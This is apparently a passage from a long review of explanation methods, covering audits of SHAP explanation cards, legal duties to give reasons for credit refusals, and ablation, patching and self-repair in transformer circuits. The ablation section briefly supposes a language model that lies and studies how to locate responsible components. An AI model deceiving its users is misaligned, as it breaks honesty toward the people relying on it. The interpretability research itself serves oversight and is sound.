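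Stability also addresses the problem shown by the theorem about deep trees. Suppose a card guarantees that, for everyone in a certain region, each of three SHAP scores is within 0.02 of the applicant's. Each person's scores plus the average prediction equal that person's prediction, so every prediction in the region is within 6 percentage points of the applicant's. If the applicant's predicted risk is 80 percent, everyone else's in the region is between 74 and 86 percent. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP scores with such a guarantee are informative if the tolerances are small enough and the region contains a large enough share of the population.

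In this example, though, the useful conclusion comes from the guarantee and would be the same whether the ratio scored 0.30 or 0.10. A card is most informative where it directly describes the model's behaviour, which Bordt and colleagues recommend testing.

### What an auditor needs to verify a card

The lender computes the card, so an auditor in an adversarial setting has to check it, which requires access to the model that made the decisions. According to the German card, similar applicants who are under 26.5 years old, have no checking account and have less than 100 marks in savings are also refused. The auditor can submit 300 made-up applications that fit this description. If the model refuses them all, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that it would approve fewer than 1 percent of applications generated in the same way. To show that there are no exceptions, the auditor would have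 to read the model itself, which is feasible for a small tree but usually not for a neural network.

The provider also has to fix its choices before it sees the results. Cards add new choices, such as the size of the region and the width of the tolerances, and a lender could try several settings and publish the most flattering result. The auditor should fix the tests in advance too, because Shanklin and colleagues showed that different tests of faithfulness can favour different explanations.

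Finally, the auditor needs the code, data and seeds to rerun the analysis. Hinns and colleagues tested how much a rerun reveals, using an example in which a provider generated ten counterfactuals for each person in a census dataset and secretly avoided those that changed sex, relationship or marital status. A rerun exposed this when the provider claimed to report the counterfactual closest to the original case. But when the provider claimed to report the one that changed the fewest features, which produces many ties, the first ten cases all matched the claim. The auditor had to check 100 cases to find eight that did not.

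A successful rerun shows that the stated procedure produces the reported explanation. It can't rule out that the provider tried other procedures and discarded them, or chose its stated rule after looking at the candidate explanations. Hinns and colleagues therefore trust standard procedures and reproducibility more than catching offenders afterwards.

Even without knowing what the provider discarded, an auditor who can rerun the explanations can vary the reference data, the grouping and the seed to see whether the conclusion changes. If the debt-to-income ratio comes first every time, it matters much less which combination the lender picked. If the order changes, the auditor can report that the ranking depends on the lender's choices. An auditor who receives only the explanations can't run these checks, and Hinns and colleagues consider it infeasible to detect cherry-picking from explanations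 alone under almost all realistic conditions.

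## Reasons for decisions that the law requires

A rejected applicant usually receives one explanation and can't query the model or rerun the analysis. Laws in the United States and the European Union still rely on such explanations to protect applicants, and bank supervisors have their own guidance on credit models. Neither the laws nor the guidance mentions a specific importance measure, but their wording suits some measures better than others.

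### What a US lender must disclose

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending, and Regulation B sets out the detailed rules. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses the loan, it must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. It can't simply cite its internal policy or say that the applicant didn't reach the minimum score.

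The official interpretation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds several points that affect the choice of measure:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender "actually considered or scored".
- The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if its connection with creditworthiness is obscure. The official example is the age of a car.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
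- The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough.
- If a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must disclose that fact.

This wording implies the first of the three meanings of "important", that the model uses the feature, applied here to a single decision. That rules out conditional Shapley values, which in the earlier example ranked income first although the model ignored it. A notice based on them would list first a factor that the lender never scored. Removal importance describes newly trained models, and permutation importance averages over all applicants, so neither gives the reasons for a particular refusal. Marginal Shapley values fit the wording better because they give no credit to a feature that the model ignores.

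The wording does not imply that changing a stated reason would change the decision. For example, a lender that names income as a reason has not promised to approve the applicant after a raise.

If the lender used a credit score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to give the applicant a second list, of up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if the number of credit inquiries is one of them. These factors don't count as the reasons for the refusal. The two lists can differ and both be correct, because the second describes the credit score rather than the lender's decision.

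### Two acceptable lists for one refusal

Regulation B does not require any particular method for choosing the reasons, but the official comments describe two acceptable ones. Both suit a scorecard, a model that gives points for each factor and adds them up. The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with an average and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. The two methods differ in whether the average covers only applicants who just passed or all applicants.

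Suppose an applicant needs 200 points and has 165.

| Factor | Applicant | Average, just passed | Average, all applicants | Shortfall against just passed | Shortfall against all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt-to-income ratio | 20 | 35 | 40 | 15 (1st) | 20 (2nd) |
| Income | 25 | 30 | 50 | 5 (4th) | 25 (1st) |
| Missed payments | 45 | 46 | 60 | 1 | 15 (3rd) |
| Account age | 20 | 30 | 32 | 10 (2nd) | 12 (4th) |
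| Recent credit applications | 25 | 33 | 30 | 8 (3rd) | 5 |
| Loan length | 30 | 28 | 31 | −2 | 1 |
| Total | 165 | 202 | 243 | 37 | 78 |

If the lender gives four reasons, the first method includes recent credit applications but not missed payments, while the second does the opposite. If the lender gives only one, the reason is the ratio under the first method and income under the second. Income hardly distinguishes this applicant from people who only just pass, because they tend to have low incomes too.

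The two methods disagree because they use different reference data, not because of estimation error or uncertainty about the model. In a model that adds up points, each shortfall is a marginal Shapley value with its sign reversed, so the methods are otherwise the same measure. One explains why this applicant failed when others barely passed, and the other shows how the applicant compares with everyone who applies.

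The comments also allow any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either one. This permits a wide range of results, because the two approved lists share three of their four factors, but no factor has the same rank in both.

Boosted trees and neural networks do not assign points to each factor, so the lender needs an importance measure to create an equivalent. The lender must then choose a version of the measure, a way to group features, and reference data. Retraining can also change the order of correlated features, so if the lender refits the model regularly, two applicants with identical records could receive different reasons a month apart.

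### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB once had specific guidance on complex models. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*, a 2022 circular confirmed that creditors using complex algorithms, including AI, in any part of a credit decision still had to give applicants specific reasons. Under the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), creditors could not rely on the checklist of reasons on the bureau's sample forms if none of those reasons accurately and specifically described the case.

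The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The bureau said the withdrawal is "not necessarily final" (quoted in *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, by the trade association America's Credit Unions), but it decided not to enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) explains how consumer lawyers can still use them in litigation.

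The withdrawal probably changes less than it seems to, because the circulars interpreted a duty that Regulation B already imposed. A checklist reason that doesn't fit the case still conflicts with the official comments, which require accuracy and make no exception for complex models. But lenders and applicants have lost a clear statement from the regulator that it would apply the rule this way.

An accurate notice can also fail to reveal discrimination. If a postcode score lowered someone's total, the lender can cite that score without mentioning that it is a proxy for race. Regulation B's separate protections against discrimination are now in dispute. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued in October 2026 over the CFPB's decision to eliminate or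 narrow three of the regulation's protections.

### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a significant decision about them entirely by automated means. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025 in a case about the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Explaining Explainability* (Bauer, Gill and colleagues, 2025) describes the dispute. A mobile phone provider had refused a woman a contract because the bureau gave her a poor score. She later obtained a score showing very good credit standing but could not get a clear explanation of the first one, and the bureau cited trade secrecy.

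The court held that she was entitled to relevant information, in a concise and intelligible form, about how the bureau had used her personal data to reach its result. A company can't use trade secrecy as an absolute defence. Like the US rule, this right concerns what a model did with one person's data. Bauer and colleagues think it could in principle extend to a model's weights if they helped the person understand and contest the result.

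They also think the court had in mind a counterfactual explanation, which could show the person what to do differently. But a counterfactual about the model shows only what the model uses, and advising the person on what to do requires answering the causal question.

A German court has come closer to specifying a measure. Bauer and colleagues report that the Regional Court of Bayreuth ordered a credit bureau in 2025 to disclose how it weighted each piece of data, and "what the score would have been without consideration of" each one. A bureau could leave out a piece of data in several ways, however. Take the applicant from the Shapley example, whose predicted loss is 1.5 above average under a model that uses the ratio and the loan length but not income:

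| How the bureau leaves out the ratio | Predicted loss | Apparent effect of the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Fills in the average ratio of all applicants | 0.3 | Raised it by 1.2 |
| Fills in the average ratio of applicants with the same income | 1.65 | Lowered it by 0.15 |
| Retrains the model without the ratio | 1.65 | Lowered it by 0.15 |

The first method attributes most of the high prediction to the ratio, and the other two suggest that the ratio helped the applicant. All three arguably satisfy the quoted words. The first better fits an order about how the bureau calculated its score, because the other two take income into account, which the bureau's calculation did not use.

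Leaving out one item at a time is also misleading when two items can substitute for each other. In the earlier example of a 90 percent predicted risk, a high ratio and a low income were interchangeable, so leaving out only one of them doesn't change the prediction. The bureau could truthfully report that only the loan length made a difference, even though the other two factors account for most of the risk.

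SHAP raises another legal problem under the GDPR because it fills in absent features with values from other people's records. Bauer and colleagues warn that a lender may have to prove that explaining decisions is compatible with the purpose for which it originally used those records. Neither court addressed this, and Bauer and colleagues infer that both considered such reuse permissible. A counterfactual test can avoid the problem because it needs only the applicant's data and access to the model.

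### Lending rules and Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which deals specifically with lenders, lets applicants ask for a clear explanation of an automated credit assessment, including its logic, its risks and its effect on the decision. The directive also refers to "the main variables". An applicant might reasonably want both a global list of the variables the model generally relies on and a local list of those that mattered in their case.

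Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on the output of a high-risk AI system affects them significantly and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk systems include most of those used for credit scoring of individuals. Unlike the GDPR right, this right also applies to decisions that are not fully automated. The organisation using the system, such as a lender, has to explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken".

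Explaining the system's role means explaining how its output affected the decision, which feature importance doesn't measure. Suppose a loan officer looks at an AI system's score and an applicant's bank statements before refusing a loan. To explain the role of the score, the lender would have to establish whether the officer would have approved the loan with a higher score. The "main elements" might then include the score, the officer's concerns about the statements and the lender's policy. The article doesn't specify whether a low score can be a main element without any account of what lowered it, whereas Regulation B clearly requires such an account. If the lender does have to explain the score, the first meaning of "important" is again the natural one.

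Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems. Article 86 is outside the chapter that contains those requirements but depends on that chapter's definition of "high-risk", so a postponement could affect it too. Anyone who wants to use the right can check the date in the current text.

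### What bank supervisors look for

Bank supervisors want to know whether a model is sound enough for the bank to rely on. On 17 April 2026, three US agencies replaced their main guidance on this subject, SR 11-7 (2011). The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers regressions, boosted trees and other traditional credit models, but excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which can carry out tasks on its own.

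The guidance contains very little about explainability. According to it, banks may check that a model's design makes sense by examining the theory behind it, but for some models other checks may be more practical, such as "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models. It doesn't define these measures, recommend one or require any. The guidance is also not enforceable, and the agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against legal violations and unsafe practices.

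To judge soundness, a reviewer needs to know both what the model uses and whether those features help to predict default, which are the first two meanings of "important". Disagreement between measures can be informative here. In the earlier model that split its weight between the ratio and a redundant proxy, the proxy had a permutation importance of 0.45 and a removal importance of zero. Only together do the two scores show that the model relies on a feature it could do without.

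Banks often buy models, and the guidance acknowledges that vendors may withhold the code and data. A bank that can run a vendor's model on its own borrowers' data can still compute permutation importance, but removal importance would require the vendor to retrain the model.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also rescinded its 1997 guidance on credit scoring and announced that the agencies would ask for information about banks' use of AI. In November, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), which uses the US government's new term for AI, introduced a framework for bank examiners. The framework covers credit decisions among other uses, and the OCC (2026) considers it more applicable to the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance leaves out.

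The OCC's supervisory framework for banks doesn't specify a measure either. According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explainability is one of several factors a bank could consider when rating a system's risk. The framework creates no new requirements and leaves existing legal duties unchanged, but it acknowledges that opaque systems can make outcomes harder to explain.

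A bank that used a language model to refuse loans would therefore still have to give applicants specific and accurate reasons. It could not safely copy those reasons from the model's own answers, because such answers often failed to match the SHAP scores in the earlier Lending Club experiment.

### Evidence from credit models

FinRegLab's study with Stanford researchers, described earlier, is the most direct evidence on whether explanation tools are good enough for these purposes. Some of the tools found relevant information about individual refusals, so a lender with a complex model can put something useful in a notice. But no tool was best at every task, so the one a lender uses for notices may not find the sources of a racial disparity.

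The experiment by Chen and colleagues on Lending Club loans favoured marginal Shapley values, but its design largely guaranteed that result. It is therefore weak evidence about notices based on boosted trees or neural networks. Caraker and colleagues found stable rankings in Lending Club data, which suggests that retraining will not always change the reasons.

None of these results shows that refused applicants understood the reasons, or that the reasons helped them correct a mistake or get a loan later.

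### Do these rights promise too much?

*An Uninterpretable Right* (2025) calls explanation rights in EU law reassuring but misleading. It argues that a legal explanation has to make the cause of a decision intelligible and justify the decision, while a machine learning model only captures statistical patterns. A counterfactual can show that a higher income would have changed the result, but not that refusing someone for a low income was legitimate. The paper accepts that explanations can help with audits but considers them an inadequate legal basis for holding anyone accountable.

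The argument is strongest where a person needs to contest the grounds for a decision. No importance score can show that a factor is a fair basis for refusing credit. For that, the lender would need evidence that the factor predicts default and a separate reason why using it is acceptable. The argument has less force against Regulation B, which requires lenders to disclose the actual reasons even when their relevance is unclear. If the age of a car lowered an applicant's score, the lender has to disclose that, and the applicant or a regulator can then ask whether the factor belongs in the model.

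Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, makes a more technical objection. Methods such as SHAP and LIME only approximate how a complex model reaches a decision, with no guarantee that the approximation is accurate or consistent. Douglas concludes that the law should restrict fully automated decisions to interpretable models, such as a small decision tree that anyone can follow from application to result. Douglas would also ban automated decisions that depend on predicting what people will choose to do, including whether they will repay a car loan. This ban would rule out most automated lending, even if the lender could explain its decisions well.

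The claim about approximation doesn't apply to every explanation of a complex model. If a lender enters a different income and the decision changes, that is an exact fact about the model, whether the model is a short scorecard or a large neural network. Such a test can also handle the two interchangeable factors that the Bayreuth method could not handle. With a cut-off of 50 percent, improving the ratio or income alone does not reverse the refusal, but a search that allowed two changes would find that improving both lowers the risk from 90 to 30 percent.

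A lender could use the same approach to check a notice before sending it, by improving the factors named in the notice and seeing whether the applicant would pass. The result depends on how much the lender improves them. In the scorecard example, raising the four factors on the first list to the averages of people who barely passed gives 203 points, enough for approval, while the second list gives only 196. If the lender uses the averages of all applicants instead, both lists lead to approval, with 227 and 237 points.

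Counterfactuals also leave the lender with a choice. Bauer and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose credit score is too low for a loan. He could pass by raising his income from 40,000 to 60,000, by reducing the share of his available credit that he uses from 85 to 30 percent, or by having fewer new accounts and a longer credit history. A bank could mention only the changes that suit it, as Alice's lender did. The first option could also be misleading advice if the model uses Bob's debt-to-income ratio as well as his income. If he pays 12,000 a year towards debts, the raise would cut that ratio from 30 to 20 percent, so a smaller raise might be enough.

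With an interpretable model such as a scorecard, anyone can verify the total, but the example above shows that two acceptable methods can still select different reasons from it. The lender could avoid selecting reasons by giving the applicant the whole table of points and the pass mark, so that they can see where they lost the most points and what would have been enough to pass. A boosted model with hundreds of features has no such table to disclose.

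Simple models may make lending less accurate. Bauer and colleagues argue that they often miss patterns that complex models detect, and so give similar scores to borrowers with very different risks. This may hurt people with short credit histories, such as young adults and recent migrants, whom a complex model might recognise as good borrowers. Bauer and colleagues accept that a simple model can do just as well when the real pattern is simple, but consider this unlikely in credit markets. A lender can check by training both kinds of model on its own records and comparing their errors, including errors for applicants with short histories. If the difference is small, the case for the complex model is weak.

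If a lender keeps a complex model, Bauer and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary should produce the explanations instead of the lender or the credit bureau. The party that benefits from a convenient answer would then no longer choose the method and reference data. The intermediary would still have to decide which question to answer. It could also run counterfactual tests that the applicant can't, and publish the conditions under which each result holds, much as Explanation Cards would.

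## Ablating components inside a neural network

The reasons in a refusal notice are features, such as income. An auditor of a large neural network may also want to know which internal parts produced an output, for example whether one part is responsible for a language model's lies. Researchers usually investigate this by disabling a part and observing what changes. The resulting importance scores conflict for some of the same reasons as feature scores, and also because a network can compensate for a disabled part without retraining.

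### Heads, MLP blocks and the residual stream

Most language models are transformers, which represent each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers and update that list in a series of layers. Researchers call this list the residual stream. As Li and Subramani (2026) explain in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, each component takes the stream as input, computes something and adds the result back, so its output can reach any later component directly.

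The two main kinds of component are attention heads and MLP blocks. An attention head moves information between tokens. For example, it can carry a name from earlier in a sentence to the point where the model predicts the next word. An MLP block processes each token separately, using thousands of simple units called neurons. After the last layer, the model uses the stream to compute a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. Tokens with higher logits are more probable.

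Much of the research uses GPT-2 small, an old and very small language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. Researchers search it for circuits, which are small sets of components responsible for a particular behaviour.

### What replaces the missing output

Ablating a component means replacing its output and leaving the rest of the network alone. The later layers still need some input, so the researcher has to choose a replacement. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare several options:

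- Zero ablation sets the output to zero.
- Mean ablation sets it to the component's average output over many inputs.
- Resample ablation uses the component's output on another input, chosen at random.
- Optimal ablation, which they propose, uses whichever constant does the least damage to the model's performance.

A simple network shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the network's output is the sum of what its components write, and we score an ablation by the average squared change in that output. For a component whose output has mean μ and variance σ², zero ablation scores μ² + σ², mean ablation σ² and resample ablation 2σ². The best constant here is the mean, so optimal ablation also scores σ². Two components then get these scores:

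| Component | Zero | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, which always writes 3 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E, which writes 2 or −2 equally often | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

D looks vital under zero ablation and irrelevant under the other three. The network depends on D's output of 3, but that output carries no information about the input because it never changes. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, similarly explains that zero ablation removes both a head's average output and its variation around that average, while mean ablation removes only the variation.

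Two of these methods closely resemble feature importance measures. Resample ablation works like permutation importance, and its score is 2σ² for the same reason. Mean ablation works like the case where the lender loses a feature and fills in its average for everyone. None of these methods corresponds to removal importance, because none of them retrains the network.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes a case like D in a tiny transformer built from a known program. The transformer outputs the share of characters so far that are x's, and one of its internal connections matters only because it carries each token's position. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection seems essential. Resample ablation replaces the connection's value with its value from another input, which carries the same position information,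 so nothing changes. Whether the connection belongs in the circuit depends on whether working out positions counts as part of the task.

The difference had already misled researchers. An earlier study graded three circuit-finding algorithms against the correct circuit for zero ablation, although all three used or approximated resample ablation. None found the whole circuit. When Miller and colleagues graded them against the correct circuit for resample ablation, and adjusted two of them to ablate connections, all three scored perfectly.

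Zero ablation can even strengthen the signal it is meant to remove. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied neurons that help language models classify statements as true or false. Suppose such a neuron outputs 3 for a true statement and 1 for a matching false one, so 2 would be neutral. Setting the output to 0 pushes the model toward "false" on both statements, more strongly than the normal output of 1 does. This hurts accuracy on the true statement but helps on the false one, so averaging over both kinds of statement could hide these opposite effects.

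### Circuit scores that depend on the ablation

The best-known circuit in GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". Researchers measure the model's performance by the margin, the correct name's logit minus the other name's. The team that found the circuit tested it by ablating everything outside it, and 87 percent of the margin remained.

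Miller and colleagues repeated this test with small changes. They used mean or resample ablation, ablated whole components or only the connections between them, and ablated at every token or only at those the circuit specifies. Some combinations scored above 100 percent and others scored below zero. A score below zero means that the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. The researchers also compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two used the same method.

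Even the order of averaging and dividing changes the result. Suppose the full model has margins of 4 and 1 on two sentences, and the circuit has a margin of 2 on both. Dividing the circuit's average margin by the full model's gives 2/2.5, or 80 percent, while averaging the percentages for each sentence, 50 and 200, gives 125 percent.

Miller and colleagues conclude that a circuit has no correct score until someone specifies the ablation, because the ablation partly defines the task. A researcher should use zero ablation if the circuit is meant to include the parts of the model that lead it to predict a name at all, and mean ablation if the question is only how the model picks the right name.

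Li and Janson think optimal ablation measures importance better than the other methods. They want to know how well the model could have performed without the component, and they distinguish two ways a replacement does damage. It deletes the component's information about the input, and it may also give later layers misleading information, which they call spoofing. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all delete the same information, because none of the replacements depends on the current input. Any damage beyond the minimum must therefore come from spoofing, and optimal ablation does the least damage by definition.

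This extra damage was large in GPT-2 small on the task with names. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11 percent as much damage as zero ablation, 18 percent as much as resample ablation and 33 percent as much as mean ablation. Li and Janson also compared each method's ranking of the components with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zero ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.91 for optimal ablation.

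Counterfactual ablation is a sensible standard for comparison because such similar sentences should cause little spoofing, but it is still only one of several ways to choose a replacement. Optimal ablation also gives D a score of zero, so it is the wrong method for finding out whether the network needs D's constant output.

### Patching from one run into another

Activation patching copies a component's output from one run of the network into another. A researcher usually runs a clean prompt and a corrupted version that changes the answer, for example by swapping names. Copying a corrupted output into the clean run shows what would break without the component, while the reverse shows how much of the right answer the component can restore.

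Each patch requires another run of the network, which is slow when there are thousands of components. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from a gradient, this time for components' outputs instead of features:

estimated effect = (corrupted output − clean output) × gradient of the answer's score

An output is a list of numbers, so the researcher does this for each number and adds up the results. The estimate assumes the score changes in a straight line between the two outputs. If the score is flat near the clean output but drops further away, attribution patching misses the drop.

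Exact patching and ablation can also disagree, because they substitute different values. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, analyses this for a network that adds up its components' outputs and answers yes if the total is positive. Let a(A) and a(B) be what a component contributes on inputs A and B. Then

- patching the component from A into B changes the total by a(A) − a(B)
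- ablating the component on B changes the total by −a(B).

Patching a component from A into B changes the total by the same amount as ablating it on B only if the component contributes nothing on A. Suppose the network has two components, and each contributes 1 on A and −0.5 on B. The total is 2 on A, so the answer is yes, and −1 on B, so the answer is no. Patching either component from A into B raises the total on B to 0.5 and changes the answer to yes. Ablating either one raises the total only to −0.5, so the answer is still no. One auditor could correctly report that either component is enough to change the answer on B, while another could correctly report that neither is needed for the original answer.

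Khemais proves that, for a single component, removing part of its output by editing the network's weights has the same effect as removing it during a run. The disagreement between Khemais's ablations and patching is therefore not caused by the fact that the ablations edit weights while patching changes outputs in a single run. The theory assumes that ablating one component leaves the others' contributions unchanged. This is often false in a transformer, where ablating a head alters the input to the next MLP block. In small transformers trained on an artificial task, the theory's predictions were worse where this interaction was larger.

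Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, found a disagreement of this kind in TabPFN-2.5, an earlier version of one of the tabular foundation models that Yasenov and Adams-Cohen tested. TabPFN-2.5 has 18 layers, each with three heads for combining features. On data where the outcome was the product of two features plus a third, patching gave similar scores, from 0.20 to 0.23, to three heads in layers 6, 12 and 13. Ablation gave the highest score, 0.076, to a head in layer 0, about five times that of any other head. The paper treats this head and the one in layer 6 as the same "Head 2", but heads in different layers normally have separate weights, so the two methods appear to have chosen different components. The study used only two artificial datasets, so it doesn't show how common such disagreement is.

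### Components that can replace each other

Suppose a network's output is 1 if component A or component B fires, plus 0.3 if component C fires. On the input we want to explain, all three fire, so the output is 1.3. We can score the components by ablating each one alone, by restoring each one alone in a run where none of them fires, or by their Shapley values:

| Component | Ablated alone | Restored alone | Shapley value |
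|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Ablating one component at a time ranks C first and makes A and B look useless. But ablating A and B together causes a drop of 1, more than three times the drop from ablating C. Restoring A and B separately gives scores that add up to 2, which overstates their combined contribution. Shapley values give A and B 0.5 each, because each component adds 1 if it comes before the other and 0 if it comes after.

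This resembles the case of the two correlated postcode features, where dropping either one and retraining barely raised the error. Their overlap was in the data. Permutation importance gave both substantial scores because it kept the deployed model fixed, and that model used both features. Keeping the network's weights fixed does not avoid the problem for A and B, which still score zero because their overlap is in the network's computation.

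*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reports that early ablation studies found that most of the 144 attention heads in the language model BERT contributed very little. It also notes that importance tests often assume that a component's effect does not depend on which others are present. If this is false, a low score can mean either that a head does nothing or that another head compensates when it is removed. Ablating heads in groups would distinguish the two, but with 144 heads there are 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three to test.

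### Self-repair

In the example, B does the same thing whether or not A is there. In real networks, later components often change their output after an ablation in a way that reduces the damage. Researchers call this self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that ablating one attention layer of a language model caused another to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and might have trained it to work with parts missing.

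Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for individual heads. A head's direct effect is what it adds to the correct token's logit without going through later components. If a head directly adds 0.5 but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair has made up the other 0.3. They found self-repair in many later heads, across several families of models and on ordinary text. It was usually incomplete, and it varied so much between tokens that the model sometimes did better without the head.

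Some self-repair comes from rescaling rather than from another component taking over. Transformers rescale the residual stream before computing the logits. Ablating a head often makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling amplifies what is left. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this could account for about 30 percent of the repair. The repair also depends on the type of ablation. For one head they examined, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been increasing it.

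Self-repair is especially strong in the circuit that completes sentences with names. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three main heads that write the correct name, but the margin changed by only 0.28 from its original 2.57 because eight known backup heads compensated. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

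Gong and colleagues find such backups by ablating each head twice, once in the intact network and once after removing the main heads, and ranking the heads by how much their effect grows. A randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact network. But the researcher must already know which heads are the main ones. When the team instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the method no longer found the backups.

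Ahmad and colleagues dispute the idea that backups switch on. In their view, many later components constantly push against an earlier one, and ablating the earlier one releases this opposition. Suppose A writes 2, and a later head R always writes 1 minus half of A's output:

| | A writes | R writes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A ablated | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| R ablated | 2 | 0 | 2 |
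| Both ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |

R follows the same rule whether or not A is working, although it looks like a backup that switches on when A fails. On this input, no test of R in the intact network could distinguish it from a head that always writes 0. Gong and colleagues prove a general version of this, so their method removes the main heads first.

Ahmad and colleagues tested their account on four language models that were judging statements true or false. They gradually weakened and then reversed the signal from the models' most important neurons. If a later component switches on in response, its contribution would stay flat and then jump, whereas if it follows a fixed rule like R's, its contribution would change in a straight line. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably to the changes, and 52 of those pushed against the original signal. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also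 predicted the components' contributions at two other strengths fairly well.

This is good evidence that fixed opposition exists and can look like repair, but weaker evidence that all self-repair works this way. The researchers chose components whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false", so the 52 out of 68 may not be typical. The straight lines also hold only within the normal range of the signal. Rushing and Nanda had concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation. On either account, ablating one component at a time can underestimate how much it normally contributes.

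### Two methods that find different circuits

Li and Subramani tested whether automated methods agree on which components form a circuit. They used five models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters each and six tasks: addition, true-or-false logic, completing sentences with names, a multiple-choice question about colours, and easier and harder science exam questions. They scored components with two refinements of attribution patching, EAP-IG and RelP. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean prompts. RelP replaces the gradient with a signal passed backwards through the network under special rules.

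For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the highest-scoring 10 percent of heads and MLP blocks. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected in at least half of the examples. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared components divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

The two methods' scores for the same example had an average rank correlation of only 0.36, and their circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23. That overlap is higher than the roughly 0.05 expected from two random selections of 10 percent, but lower than the 0.56 between EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks. With 100 components per circuit, the two methods would share about 37 on the same task, while EAP-IG's circuits for the two different tasks would share about 72. The choice of method therefore affected the circuit more than the choice of task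 did.

Part of the reason is that EAP-IG tends to select MLP blocks, and the same blocks come up for every task. In the two Gemma models, MLP blocks made up more than 90 percent of EAP-IG's circuits. The methods also differ in what they estimate. RelP calculates its signal in the corrupted run, so it estimates what a component could restore, while EAP-IG averages over points between the two runs. As the example with A and B shows, components that can replace each other may score high on restoration and low on ablation. Some of the disagreement may therefore not be due to an error in either method.

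On most tasks, ablating a task's circuit reduced accuracy more than ablating a random set of components of the same size and mix. However, ablating another task's circuit was almost as harmful, with a difference of 0.7 percentage points for EAP-IG's circuits and 5.4 for RelP's. A researcher who tested only addition could correctly report that the model needs the addition circuit to add, but miss that it needs the same components to answer science questions.

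When Li and Subramani built circuits from single neurons instead, the circuits were specific to their tasks. Ablating a task's own circuit did 27 to 29 points more damage than ablating another's. But the important neurons differed between examples. A task's circuit contained only about 4 percent of the neurons selected for a typical example, compared with 78 to 89 percent for heads and MLP blocks, which recur across examples but serve many tasks.

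### Where the methods agree

Methods can agree closely when they estimate the same quantity. *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka et al., 2026) compared attribution patching with full activation patching on Llama-3.1-70B, which has 5,120 heads, using a task that required completing abstract patterns. The two methods shared 95 percent of their top 20 heads, and their scores had a correlation of 0.98. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.60, perhaps because most heads had effects close to zero and tiny errors could reorder them. Attribution patching was therefore a good way to find the most important heads in this model, but not to rank the rest.

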